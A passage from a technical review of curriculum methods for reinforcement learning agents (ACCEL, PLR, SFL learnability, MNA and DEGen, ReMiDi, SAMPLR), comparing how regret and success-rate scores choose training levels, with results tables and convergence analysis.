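| Rough ground | 73% | 23% | 13% |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Extremely challenging | 12% | 1% | 2% |

Extremely challenging courses made up a growing share of ACCEL's buffer, and ACCEL needed less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps to reach comparable levels, though the paper's introduction gives a figure ten times smaller. POET has a bonus for unfamiliar courses that pushes the parameters upwards, whereas ACCEL reached its courses by selecting only for high scores.

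On six of the hardest courses that POET had solved, ACCEL students completed between 0% and 12% of attempts. The comparison disadvantages ACCEL because each POET agent solved one fixed version of a course, while ACCEL students met a new random version in every attempt. POET also aims to produce a specialist for each course, whereas ACCEL aims to produce one agent that can handle them all. ACCEL's 12% on extreme terrain is six times the next best result, but its robot still falls or stops in seven of every eight attempts.

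ACCEL differs from robust PLR in two ways, editing and starting from simple levels, and the researchers tested how much each contributes. In the mazes, nearly all of the improvement came from editing. Students scored 88% when ACCEL started from random mazes and 90% when it started from empty rooms. On the eight-parameter terrain, the starting point mattered more. Editing random terrain gave an average return of 141, compared with 103 for PLR, and starting from easy terrain raised it to 203. Part of ACCEL's advantage on this terrain therefore depends on the developer knowing what an easy level looks like. The researchers concede that this isn't always possible. In hide-and-seek, for example, a level that is easy for the agent may be complicated to design.

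Replacing random edits with learned ones didn't help. The researchers trained a network to make the edits that most increased positive value loss. Students trained with this editor solved 74% of the test mazes after 10,000 updates, compared with 79% for students trained with random edits. Students solved 58% when the researchers drew extra random mazes instead of editing.

### Replay since 2025

The procedure for choosing levels from the buffer has hardly changed, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* still uses the formula that mixes score with staleness. Recent work has instead changed the score, the way edited levels follow one another, and the student.

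Positive value loss favors levels where the student does better than it expected, but on difficult levels the student usually does worse. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* replaces it with maximized negative advantage, which favors levels where the student reached promising positions and then wasted them. Suppose the predicted value is 0.2 at the start of a maze, rises to 0.6 at a junction and falls to 0.1 after a wrong turn. If the predictions are right, some policy can reach that junction and get 0.6, so the wrong turn lowered the student's expected return by about 0.5. The new score averages such losses over the episode, whereas positive value loss would be 0 if the student went on to fail. Because a value network can wrongly predict success in an unsolvable maze, the method gives a score of 0 to any level that the student has never solved.

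The new score improved every kind of teacher the researchers tried, including replay. They also found that replay methods fail in larger mazes with keys and doors, because the random generator almost never makes a maze that needs the key. Their own teacher, DEGen, is a network that builds each part of the maze just before the student sees it, so it can receive a reward after each part, whereas PAIRED's adversary gets one reward for the whole maze. DEGen matched or beat replay in small mazes and did much better in large ones.

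*TRACED* keeps the idea of estimating regret but adds the student's error in predicting what the environment will do next, along with a measure of how training on one level affects performance on others. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, give up regret altogether and score a level by how far training on it moves the student's network. After the student plays a new level, PACE makes a trial update to the network's weights, from w to w′, and then discards it. The score is

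S = ‖w′ − w‖² / α

where α is the step size. If the update is a single small step along the gradient of the expected return, this equals the gain in return on that level, to a first approximation. The student needs no extra attempts for the calculation. In practice, an update estimated from a few attempts also contains noise, and the squared length counts the noise as progress. The guarantee for robust PLR doesn't carry over either, since the curator no longer seeks regret.

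On unfamiliar mazes, the middle half of PACE's results averaged 0.964, against 0.808 for the strongest baseline. The average shortfall from a perfect score was 0.172, compared with 0.299. PACE's two figures imply that the worst quarter of its results averaged only about 0.4, so it still did badly on some combinations of student and maze.

*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* still uses positive value loss but changes when edits happen. ACCEL edits a level as soon as the student has replayed it, even if the student hasn't mastered it. The new method, PATH, follows many chains of increasingly hard levels and moves along a chain only when the student's average return on the current level reaches a threshold. If that takes too many attempts, PATH abandons the chain and starts another from a simple level. It chooses among the chains at random until enough of them have ended,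 then favours those with a high positive value loss.

PATH students solved 98% of attempts in ten hand-made mazes, while ACCEL and PLR students solved around 80%. On 1,000 random walker terrains, the success rates were 11% for PATH, 4% for ACCEL and 2% for PLR. PATH never left its random phase in the mazes, so the best maze result in this comparison came from moving on only after success, not from a regret score. On the walker, PATH switched to choosing levels by score after about 8,000 updates, and both phases contributed. Random choice led early on but then stalled, while choice by score kept improving. PATH needs the developer to supply an ordering of levels from easier to harder, just as ACCEL needs a simple start.

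Replay can also fail because the student stops learning. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained PLR students for 2 billion steps in Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics puzzles of three sizes. On the larger puzzles, the weights of the student's network kept growing, and its value predictions became a poorer guide to which attempts would go well. Positive value loss, which is calculated from those predictions, stayed high for the largest puzzles, so PLR kept replaying levels that the student rarely solved.

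The researchers then kept the curriculum rule fixed and made two changes to the student. They capped the size of its weights and had its value network predict a distribution over ranges of return instead of a single number. Together, the changes improved PLR, ACCEL and a method that selects levels by success rate, at all three puzzle sizes and with no extra simulation. On the largest puzzles, capping the weights accounted for most of the improvement. The experiments don't prove that growing weights caused the decline, but when a replay method stalls in a hard environment, its choice of levels may not be the only cause.

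## The case for levels the agent sometimes solves

Replay methods choose levels by score, so a misleading score gives the student the wrong levels. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues argue that the two usual scores, positive value loss and MaxMC, measure regret poorly, and that a teacher does better by choosing levels the student solves only some of the time. They rank each level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on that level.

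### Why p(1 − p)

If a level gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and some policy always succeeds on it, then the student's regret is 1 − p, where p is the student's probability of success.

| Success rate p | Regret, 1 − p | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Suppose the student almost never solves one level, solves a second about half the time, and almost always solves a third. A teacher that selects levels by regret picks the first, while one that selects by learnability picks the second and ranks the other two equally low.

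Rutherford and colleagues interpret p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level, as an expected improvement. When only success brings reward, p is the chance that an attempt gives the student something to learn from, and 1 − p is the most the student can still gain. The product is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the student is.

The formula comes from *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), which analysed a student that chooses once between two actions. The wrong action never succeeds, and the right one succeeds with probability p\*, so p\* is the best success rate any policy can reach. The student learns by REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

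1. A failed attempt brings no reward, so it changes nothing. The student learns only from the share p of attempts that succeed.
2. After a success, the student's parameters move towards the best policy by 2η(1 − q), where η is the learning rate and q is the probability that the student picks the right action.
3. Since p = q × p\*, the expected movement per attempt is 2ηp(1 − p/p\*).

If p\* is 1, this is proportional to p(1 − p). For other values, Tzannetos and colleagues rank tasks by p(p\* − p), the success rate multiplied by the regret, so learnability is regret weighted by the success rate. The derivation assumes that practice on one task doesn't affect any other, though the purpose of training on many levels is to learn skills that carry over. It therefore supports using the formula to make fast progress on the chosen level, but provides little evidence about robustness on other levels.

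Tzannetos and colleagues also tested p and 1 − p separately. In one task the student steered a point mass through a gate, and in another it rearranged markers on a grid. After a million training steps, choosing tasks by p(1 − p) gave students average rewards of 0.84 and 0.76 on the training tasks. Choosing by p alone gave 0.50 and 0.11, and choosing by 1 − p alone gave 0.01 on both, because it kept sending students to tasks they could not do. Uniform sampling gave 0.36 and 0.64. But measuring p for every task brought the total simulation to 17 million steps for the first task and 34 million for the second. Using the value network's prediction in place of p removed the extra simulation and gave rewards of 0.71 on both tasks, about the same as PLR's 0.69 and 0.70.

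### What the usual scores pick out

Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores in JaxNav, a simulator they built in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal across an 11 × 11 m map. Walls fill up to 60% of the map. The robot senses them only through a simulated laser scanner, and it sets its speed and turning rate continuously.

They ran the best student from their PLR runs with MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the student on these levels again and compared each level's scores with its success rate. On solvable levels regret falls as the success rate rises, so a good estimate of regret should fall too. Instead, the two usual scores, MaxMC and positive value loss, rose with success rate, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.51. The absolute value loss, PLR's original score, was almost unrelated to success,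 with a correlation of 0.07.

MaxMC showed no relation to learnability either. Positive value loss was weakly related to it, but mastered levels often scored as high as half-solved ones. The researchers suspect the value network is the cause, because both scores depend on its predictions of the robot's return, and those predictions are poor when the robot sees little of the map.

This is one student in one environment, and the even bins make half-solved levels far more common than they are among random levels. The replay buffers provide stronger evidence. Averaged over training, students solved the levels in PLR's buffers about 85% of the time and those in ACCEL's buffers 94% to 97% of the time. The average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25, so nearly every stored level was one the student either always solved or always failed. The 50 top-scoring levels in each buffer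 were no better. Much of the training therefore went to levels the student had already mastered.

### Sampling For Learnability

The method that Rutherford and colleagues propose, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), has no value-based score, no editing and no staleness term:

1. Draw N random levels.
2. Run the current student on each for L steps, without training.
3. Work out p and p(1 − p) for each level.
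4. Keep the K levels with the highest learnability as the new buffer, and discard the old one.
5. For the next T updates, train the student on batches in which a share ρ of the levels comes from the buffer, each stored level being equally likely, and the rest are new random levels.
6. Go back to step 1.

The defaults are N = 5,000, L = 2,000, K = 1,000, T = 50 and ρ = 0.5. In JaxNav, a smaller buffer of 100 levels and ρ = 1 worked better. With those settings, the student trained only on the top 2% of each sample. The scores are never more than T updates old, so SFL does not need PLR's staleness term.

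Choosing levels this way requires extra simulation. In JaxNav with one robot, each new buffer takes 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million steps, while the 50 updates that follow train on about 6.6 million. Yet a full run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR and 84 for robust PLR. Graphics cards can simulate thousands of these levels in parallel, and steps that involve no learning take little compute.

### Testing students on their own worst levels

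Researchers had mostly tested students on a handful of hand-drawn mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that these mazes are arbitrary and don't test the main promise of UED, good performance on the worst solvable level. In their own test, each student attempts each of 10,000 random solvable levels 10 times. They then run the student again on the α% of levels where it did worst and report only the success rate from this second run.

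The second run matters because some levels rank among the worst through bad luck. Gilewicz and colleagues, who use a similar test for four-legged robots, give an example with 2,000 levels, each of which a policy solves exactly half the time. With four attempts per level, the worst quarter appears to have a success rate of 0.19. Running those levels again would give a rate of about 0.5.

The test still draws its levels from the random generator, so long corridors and labyrinths are as rare as they are in random training. It measures robustness within the generator's range, and hand-drawn mazes remain the better test of unfamiliar structure.

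SFL had the highest success rate on the worst levels in all four environments tested. The table below instead shows the share of 10,000 random solvable levels that students in the same experiments solved in at least 90% of attempts. The rates are averages over ten training runs, or five for four-robot JaxNav.

| Method | JaxNav, one robot | JaxNav, four robots | Minigrid maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFL | 98.0% | 82.8% | 98.6% |
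| PLR with MaxMC | 96.3% | 68.4% | 98.2% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 94.6% | 49.4% | 98.4% |
| Domain randomization | 93.9% | 71.0% | 96.4% |

With four robots, the established methods did no better than training on random levels, and ACCEL did much worse. In the maze, almost every method solved almost all the levels, and the methods also performed similarly on the hand-drawn mazes. SFL's advantage in the maze came from one or two percent of the levels. The worst-case test measures performance on those levels, but they are a small part of what the student can do.

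The fourth environment, XLand-Minigrid, is a grid world in which each task has a goal and its own set of rules. The tasks come from a ready-made collection of three million, so ACCEL, which needs to edit levels, doesn't apply. Given the same computing time, SFL beat PLR and domain randomization. SFL selected tasks with fewer rules than average throughout training, while PLR started near the average and shifted towards easier tasks.

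### When the regret is exact

These results could mean that regret is the wrong objective, or that the estimates of it are bad. Rutherford and colleagues distinguished between these with an oracle, a method that uses information a normal teacher lacks. It follows the SFL procedure but ranks levels by 1 − p and samples only levels known to be solvable, where 1 − p is very close to the true regret.

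In JaxNav with one robot, the oracle was the only method that matched SFL, both on the worst levels and on a hand-drawn test set. Its students solved 98.4% of the 10,000 levels at least 90% of the time, compared with 98.0% for SFL. They almost always failed on 37 levels, compared with 28 for SFL, 91 for PLR and 179 for domain randomization. The oracle's score did badly when it was not restricted to solvable levels, because it filled the buffer with impossible ones.

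Regret was therefore a good target in this environment, and the problem was the estimates of it. Swapping the scores between methods led to the same conclusion. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse with either of the usual scores.

Monette and colleagues use a teacher that keeps a probability for each stored level. They tested it with exact regret in the Minigrid maze, where a program can compute the best return. On the worst solvable levels, students trained with exact regret did much better than those trained with any other method, including SFL. Exact regret is not available in XLand-Minigrid, where their teacher beat earlier methods only when it used learnability, not positive value loss.

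The precise shape of the learnability curve seems to matter less than its two ends. Rutherford and colleagues tried other scores that are also 0 when p is 0 or 1:

- **Falling with p:** a score that is high just above p = 0 and drops steadily to 0, which approximates regret on levels the student has solved at least once. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-Minigrid.
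- **Rising with p:** a score that favours levels the student nearly always solves. It did much worse in JaxNav, though it came closest to learnability in XLand-Minigrid.
- **Flat:** the same score for every level that the student sometimes solves and sometimes fails. It was worse than learnability in both environments but still beat PLR, and ACCEL where ACCEL applied.

Much of SFL's advantage comes simply from discarding levels that the student always or never solves. The researchers argue for keeping learnability because it worked most consistently across the two environments.

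The first of these alternatives has since been used to train language models. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes a teacher that has the model attempt each reasoning problem n times. If s attempts succeed, the problem's regret is 1 − s/n, or 0 if s is 0. For example, a problem solved once in eight attempts has a regret of 0.875.

### Where learnability breaks down

The score needs a clear line between success and failure, and levels without randomness. Suppose a door on the only route to the goal is locked at random in half of all episodes. A student that reaches the best possible success rate, 0.5, has no regret left, but the level's learnability is 0.25, the maximum. SFL would keep replaying this level for the rest of training. Tzannetos and colleagues also warn that when the best achievable success rate is below 0.5 on every task, the formula ranks tasks higher the closer the student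 is to mastering them.

When rewards aren't simply 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the student's returns over several attempts is an obvious substitute. Monette and colleagues found that in several environments it was also large on levels where the student did very badly. They multiply it by a bell curve centred on the average return of the whole buffer, so that only levels of middling difficulty score high. With this score, their teacher and SFL both beat PLR with MaxMC in Craftax, a survival game with many different achievements. The score still requires levels without randomness.

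Even a clear success signal can mislead if the student ignores the level's goal. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, which uses learnability in Craftax, describes students that did this because easy rewards were closer. The language model that wrote the levels could not distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goals the student was ignoring. Adding a large bonus for reaching the goal made the learnability estimates accurate again.

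The extra simulation can also be slow. In the XLand-Minigrid experiments of Monette and colleagues, an SFL run took over nine hours and a PLR run under three. With a slow physics simulator, the gap could be much larger. SFL also finds levels by random sampling, so it can't train students on levels that the generator almost never makes. A teacher that follows learnability no longer gains exactly what the student loses, so the equilibrium guarantee for minimax regret doesn't apply.

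### The reply: estimate regret better

If the regret estimates are at fault, researchers can also improve them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, by Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, does this with a score called maximized negative advantage (MNA), which starts from a lower bound on regret.

In a level without randomness, the student can always retrace a route it has already taken. If it passed through state sₜ, then some policy can walk to sₜ and carry on from there as the student would. The best return on the level is at least what that policy gets, so

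Regret ≥ max over t of [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ)] − V(s₀)

In the earlier example, the predicted value was 0.2 at the start of a maze, 0.6 at a junction and 0.1 after a wrong turn. Ignoring the discount, the bound is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The bound holds only if V is exact, and a learned value network often overestimates. Mead and colleagues therefore look only a limited number of steps ahead and subtract the value of the state the student reached, instead of the state where it began. In the example this gives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. They blend the results for different numbers of steps and average them over the episode. This average is an estimate and no longer a strict bound, but it needs far fewer attempts than a success rate does.

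MNA gives a score of 0 to any level the student has never solved, as learnability does when p = 0. Both approaches therefore skip levels that are solvable but still too hard for the student, and rely on easier levels to bring them within reach.

The second half of the proposal is DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation for UED), the teacher that builds a maze while the student explores it:

1. The student starts in a grid whose tiles are all undecided.
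2. The teacher fills in every undecided tile in the student's 5 × 5 view, choosing a tile and then its content: wall, floor, goal, key or door.
3. The student takes a step. If new tiles come into view, the teacher fills those in too.
4. At the end of the episode, each of the teacher's choices earns the part of the MNA score that the student's steps produced between that choice and the next one.

Tiles that the student never sees add no noise to the teacher's reward, because DEGen never builds them.

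Mead and colleagues trained eight students per method and tested them on hand-designed levels. In the key mazes, the student must fetch a key to unlock a door that blocks the way to the goal. In Sokoban, it must push boxes onto marked tiles. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Maze | Key maze, 13 × 13 | Key maze, 21 × 21 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | – | 0% |
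| SFL | 88% | 68% | – | 2% |
| PLR with positive value loss | 75% | 3% | – | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | – | 36% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | – | 51% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 43% | 36% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 31% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 80% | 49% |

In the first two columns, SFL beat PLR with either of the old scores, as Rutherford and colleagues would predict, but lost to PLR with the new one. Mead and colleagues attribute SFL's weakness in the key mazes to its considering only how an episode ends, since the course of the episode shows where the student went wrong. DEGen's lead over the best replay method was small in the first two columns and at 17 × 17 tiles, where it averaged 78% against 77% for PLR with MNA. Its lead was large at 21 × 21.

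Sokoban doesn't fit the pattern. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and ACCEL did best with MaxMC, while MNA more than halved its success rate. The researchers suspect that MaxMC works better where most of the levels the student can solve are already hard. SFL probably scored 2% because it needs random levels that the student sometimes solves, and few may exist early in training.

The comparison gave every student the same number of updates, but a DEGen run in the maze took 26 hours, an SFL run 11 and a PLR run 7. DEGen also requires knowing which parts of a level the student is about to see, which is easy on a grid but hard in a three-dimensional game or on a real robot.

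### Comparisons by other groups

In simulated driving, *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that no score was best at every training set size. Scores based on success rates did well at all sizes and best on the largest. MaxMC was the most reliable of the regret estimates, and positive value loss was weak on small sets but improved on larger ones.

The quadruped benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues contains two pairs of methods that differ only in whether they score levels by positive value loss or learnability. The first pair uses robust PLR. On structured terrain that no method had trained on, learnability had the higher average on all five robots, with the widest gap on a robot called Barkour (45.2% against 37.0%). The second pair uses a version of ACCEL whose edits also make the terrain steeper or rougher. In this pair, positive value loss had the higher average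 on four of the five robots, including Barkour (41.6% against 37.2%). Most of the other gaps were small compared with the variation between runs.

One possible reason the results are closer here than in JaxNav is that the value network received the height of the ground around the robot, though the robot's own controller did not. The network could therefore distinguish one terrain from another, which Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value network in JaxNav failed to do.

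## Whether minimax regret is the right target

Better estimates of regret help only if high-regret levels are worth training on. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that a teacher that knows the exact regret of every level can still stop a student from learning.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Their example mixes two kinds of level. In a T-maze, the student turns left or right and receives +1 if the goal is on that side and −1 if it isn't. The student can't see the goal, so T-mazes with the goal on the left look identical to those with the goal on the right. The other levels are ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0.

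Suppose the student turns left with probability q. When the goal is on the left, its expected return is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The best possible return is 1, so its regret is 2(1 − q). When the goal is on the right, its regret is 2q. The two regrets add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more, and both equal 1 only when q = 1/2, which means tossing a fair coin.

Researchers call this remainder irreducible regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define it by splitting the expected regret on any mixture of levels into two parts:

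expected regret = (return of the best single policy for the mixture − student's return) + irreducible regret

Training can only reduce the part in brackets. On an even mixture of the two T-mazes, every policy has an average return of 0, so that part is 0 and the irreducible regret is 1.

If a regret-maximizing teacher presents each T-maze half the time, it scores 1, and switching to an ordinary maze would score at most 0.9. The student averages 0 whichever way it turns in the T-mazes, so it has nothing to learn from them. Neither side can gain by changing alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The student may reach it without having learned to solve a single ordinary maze. Even if it stands still in all of them, its largest regret is 1, the smallest achievable, so its policy is as much a minimax regret policy as one that solves them all. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret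 stagnation.

The theorem that a minimax regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible doesn't help here, because it assumes that some policy succeeds on every solvable level, and no policy can always succeed on both T-mazes. The rival scores don't help either. A student that tosses a coin solves each T-maze half the time, which gives both mazes the highest possible learnability. Once the student has solved a T-maze, MaxMC also gives it a score of about 1.

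### Solving the game again on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues keep minimax regret but add a rule for choosing among the policies that achieve it. They call this refinement Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret.

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game. The solution consists of a policy and the set of levels that the teacher uses at equilibrium.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour on every history that can arise when it plays those levels.
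3. Take those levels away from the teacher and solve the game again. The student may now change its behaviour only on other histories.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the teacher has used every level.

In the example, the T-mazes come first and the student learns to pick a direction at random. In the next round, the teacher can choose only ordinary mazes. These look different from T-mazes, so the student is free to learn them.

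Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves the student's regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises its highest regret on the remaining ones, because the student can always keep its old policy. The final policy is therefore a minimax regret policy. They also prove that, on every history that can arise under the final policy, the student acts as if it had some belief about which level it is in and updated that belief by Bayes' rule. The proofs assume a finite level space and an equilibrium in every round, and they don't guarantee the lowest possible regret on the later levels. For example, if an ordinary maze looked like a T-maze at the start, the student would still have to toss a coin there.

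Beukman and colleagues show that demanding minimax regret afresh after every history can increase a student's worst-case regret. Suppose a student is in level A or level B, and chance sends it to the room with the same letter as its level 99% of the time and to the other room 1% of the time. It must then bet $100 on which level it is in. Betting on the room's letter earns $98 on average on either level, a regret of $2. But if the student recomputes its regret in room A and ignores how likely each level was to send it there, a wrong bet has a regret of $200 on either level, so it minimizes its worst-case regret by tossing a coin. A student that does this in both rooms earns nothing on average and has a regret of $100.

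### ReMiDi and its tests

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) approximates this procedure with a series of replay buffers:

1. Run robust PLR on the first buffer for a fixed number of updates, on the assumption that training is then close to equilibrium.
2. Start a new buffer. For each candidate level, replay the student's actions on the levels in the earlier buffers and compare the observations.
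3. Reject the candidate if its whole history matches one from an earlier buffer.
4. Train the same student on the new buffer, but only on the parts of each episode that it can tell apart from the earlier levels.

The student doesn't practise the earlier levels again, so it may forget them. The comparison in step 2 also relies on environments without randomness.

Beukman and colleagues first tested the idea on a game with six levels and two actions. When each level had its own observation, an ordinary regret teacher led the student to the best policy on all six. They then grouped the levels into pairs that shared an observation. The lowest achievable worst-case regret was 1 on one pair and 0.175 on each of the other two. The ordinary teacher soon served only levels from the first pair, and the student's regret on the others stayed higher than necessary. With ReMiDi, the student reached the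 lowest achievable regret on every pair.

In a second game the student had to pull the correct lever out of 64. On half of the randomly generated levels it could see which lever was correct, and the reward was +1 for that lever and −1 for any other. On the rest the answer was hidden, and the rewards were +10 and −10. Pulling levers at random has a regret of about 19.7 on the hidden levels, where no policy can do better, and about 2 on the visible ones. Students trained with robust PLR practised almost only on hidden levels and failed on the visible ones. ReMiDi students also solved about 1 in 64 hidden levels, but they solved every visible one.

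The maze results were similar. Half of all random levels were T-mazes, and robust PLR with exact regret trained almost exclusively on those, so its students did poorly on the standard test mazes, while ReMiDi's did better. When the researchers replaced the T-mazes with mazes where the student received no observations, robust PLR again trained almost only on the levels with irreducible regret. Its students still solved many test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's.

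The last test used simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk forward while a disturbance altered its actions. On the others it had to guess whether one component of its action should be positive or negative, and received +10,000 if it was right and −10,000 if it was wrong. The table shows the average return over ten runs for walking without disturbances.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
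|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Minimax return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

These margins are large, but the researchers built every environment to contain irreducible regret. They also left out domain randomization, a natural comparison because half of the random mazes were ordinary. The experiments therefore show that ReMiDi repairs a regret teacher, but not that it beats training on random levels.

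Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. This is partly because a single policy can often do well on all the levels, and partly because current scores measure regret too loosely to identify the levels where it is irreducible. They expect the problem to grow as the scores improve, which complicates the case for better regret estimates.

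### When the teacher changes the odds

In a T-maze, the student knows nothing about where the goal is. In other problems, the developer often knows how likely each hidden possibility is, but a regret teacher ignores that knowledge. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the car can't see the ice in advance. A teacher that often generates icy roads gives the student useful practice, but also teaches it that ice is common. The car may then drive very slowly in fair weather.

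The student learns how common each condition is in its training levels without being told. Suppose 1% of real days are icy, and the road has a faint shine on 90% of icy days and 10% of dry ones. When the road shines, the true chance of ice is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. If the teacher makes half the training days icy, the same shine means a 90% chance of ice in training, and the student learns to drive as if ice were that likely.

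Jiang and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. It is harmless when the student can work out the hidden fact from its history, because the odds no longer matter. It can also be harmless when the best action is the same whatever the hidden fact is. The damage comes from aleatoric parameters, the features of a level that are set by chance and that the student can't determine from what it has observed.

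The right answer in their first experiment is clearly to always eat the banana. The student passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the student can't tell which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. The apple is correct 70% of the time, so always eating apples earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average and always eating bananas earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.

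Minimax regret gives a different answer because it doesn't use the 70% probability that the apple is correct. If the student eats the apple with probability a, its regret is 3(1 − a) when the apple is correct and 10a when the banana is. These are equal at a = 3/13, so the minimax regret policy eats the apple about 23% of the time whatever the true odds. With apples correct 70% of the time, it earns 2.79 on average, not much below the best possible. If apples were correct 90% of the time, it would earn 1.39, compared with 2.7 for always eating the apple.

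In practice, training went worse than this calculation suggests. The robust PLR teacher kept switching which fruit was correct, and its students did worst. Domain randomization uses the true odds, but its students struggled to get through the rooms and levelled off at a return of about 1. The remedy was to let the teacher choose only the rooms and to draw the correct fruit at random with the true odds. Students trained this way solved more complex layouts than either of the other groups.

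That remedy, called naive grounding, gives up control over the hidden feature, so a driving student would rarely practise on ice. SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the teacher keep this control and corrects what the student learns from each step:

1. The teacher replays a level, which may have far more ice than usual.
2. At each step, a belief model takes the student's history and draws a possible state of the world, including where the ice is, according to the true odds.
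3. The student chooses its action from what it really observes.
4. A second simulator applies that action in the drawn state and returns a reward and a next state.
5. The student trains on this imagined outcome instead of the real one.

The teacher therefore controls how often the student gets into unusual situations, but the student still learns the true odds of what happens in them. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the resulting policy is close to the best possible under the true odds on every level that can occur, including rare ones. Training on levels drawn with the true odds guarantees this only on average.

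"Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design" tests SAMPLR in car racing with invisible black ice, on which the car can neither brake nor accelerate. In training, about 6% of track tiles were icy on average. The table gives the average returns over ten runs on the Formula One tracks.

| Share of icy tiles | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
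|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding at the usual odds of ice and did better than every other method on icier tracks, with a lead well beyond chance at 40% and 60% ice. Robust PLR did worst in every row. Its students met less ice than students trained on random levels, probably because dry tracks allow higher returns and so leave more room for regret. The teacher had made the odds too optimistic, which is not the problem that the self-driving example suggests.

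SAMPLR needs a simulator that can jump to any state, knowledge of the true odds, and a teacher that gives some probability to everything that can really happen. The racing experiment also used an exact belief model. Beukman and colleagues object to the last requirement because a regret teacher can put all its probability on levels with irreducible regret. When nobody knows the true odds but some real examples are available, *DRED* (2024) proposes generating new training levels close to those examples. *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (2024) likewise ties a robot's training tasks to real-world data.

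### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Both repairs inherit the condition attached to PAIRED's theorem, that training has reached a Nash equilibrium. Recent work such as *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* still states the guarantee with that condition. In the game that Monette and colleagues proved to converge, yᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to level θᵢ, and the two players pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

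f(x, y) = Σᵢ yᵢ × Regret(πₓ, θᵢ) − α Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

The student adjusts its network weights x to lower f, and the teacher adjusts y to raise it. The last term is the teacher's entropy bonus, and α sets its strength. The bonus makes the teacher's best reply change smoothly as the student changes, with each yᵢ proportional to exp(regret / α). At α = 0.05, for example, a level with a regret of 0.5 is about 7 times as likely as one with 0.4. Without the bonus, the best reply would put all the probability on the level with the highest regret, and could jump to another level after a tiny change in the student. Because the teacher has one best reply to each student and learns much faster than the student, it can stay close to that reply throughout training.

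The proof also assumes that episodes, rewards and the set of levels are finite. The student must give every action, and the teacher every level, at least some minimum probability. The student's network must respond smoothly to changes in its weights, and the student must learn by plain gradient steps. The score must also make the game zero-sum, which rules out learnability but not regret.

Under these assumptions, training at some point reaches weights where the gradient of the student's worst-case objective is as small as desired, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training stays there. A small gradient also doesn't prove that the policy is good, since a student that almost never reaches any goal has a gradient close to 0 too.

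The theorem's step sizes are also far from practical ones. The student's step size is on the order of α²/ℓ³, where ℓ bounds how sharply f can curve. With episodes of 250 steps, returns of at most 1, a minimum action probability of 0.01 and the network's two smoothness constants set to 1, ℓ is about 21 million, so at α = 0.05 the step size is on the order of 10⁻²⁵. Monette and colleagues used 0.001 in their maze experiments.

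Their practical algorithm also replaces low-scoring levels during training and uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which reuses each batch of experience for several updates and limits how far the policy moves. In XLand-Minigrid they set α to 0, which removes the term the proof depends on. Their gains there and in Craftax came with learnability scores, so the theorem doesn't cover those gains. The maze results with exact regret fit the theory best, but that training also departed from the theory's assumptions.

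### Stalled training with other causes

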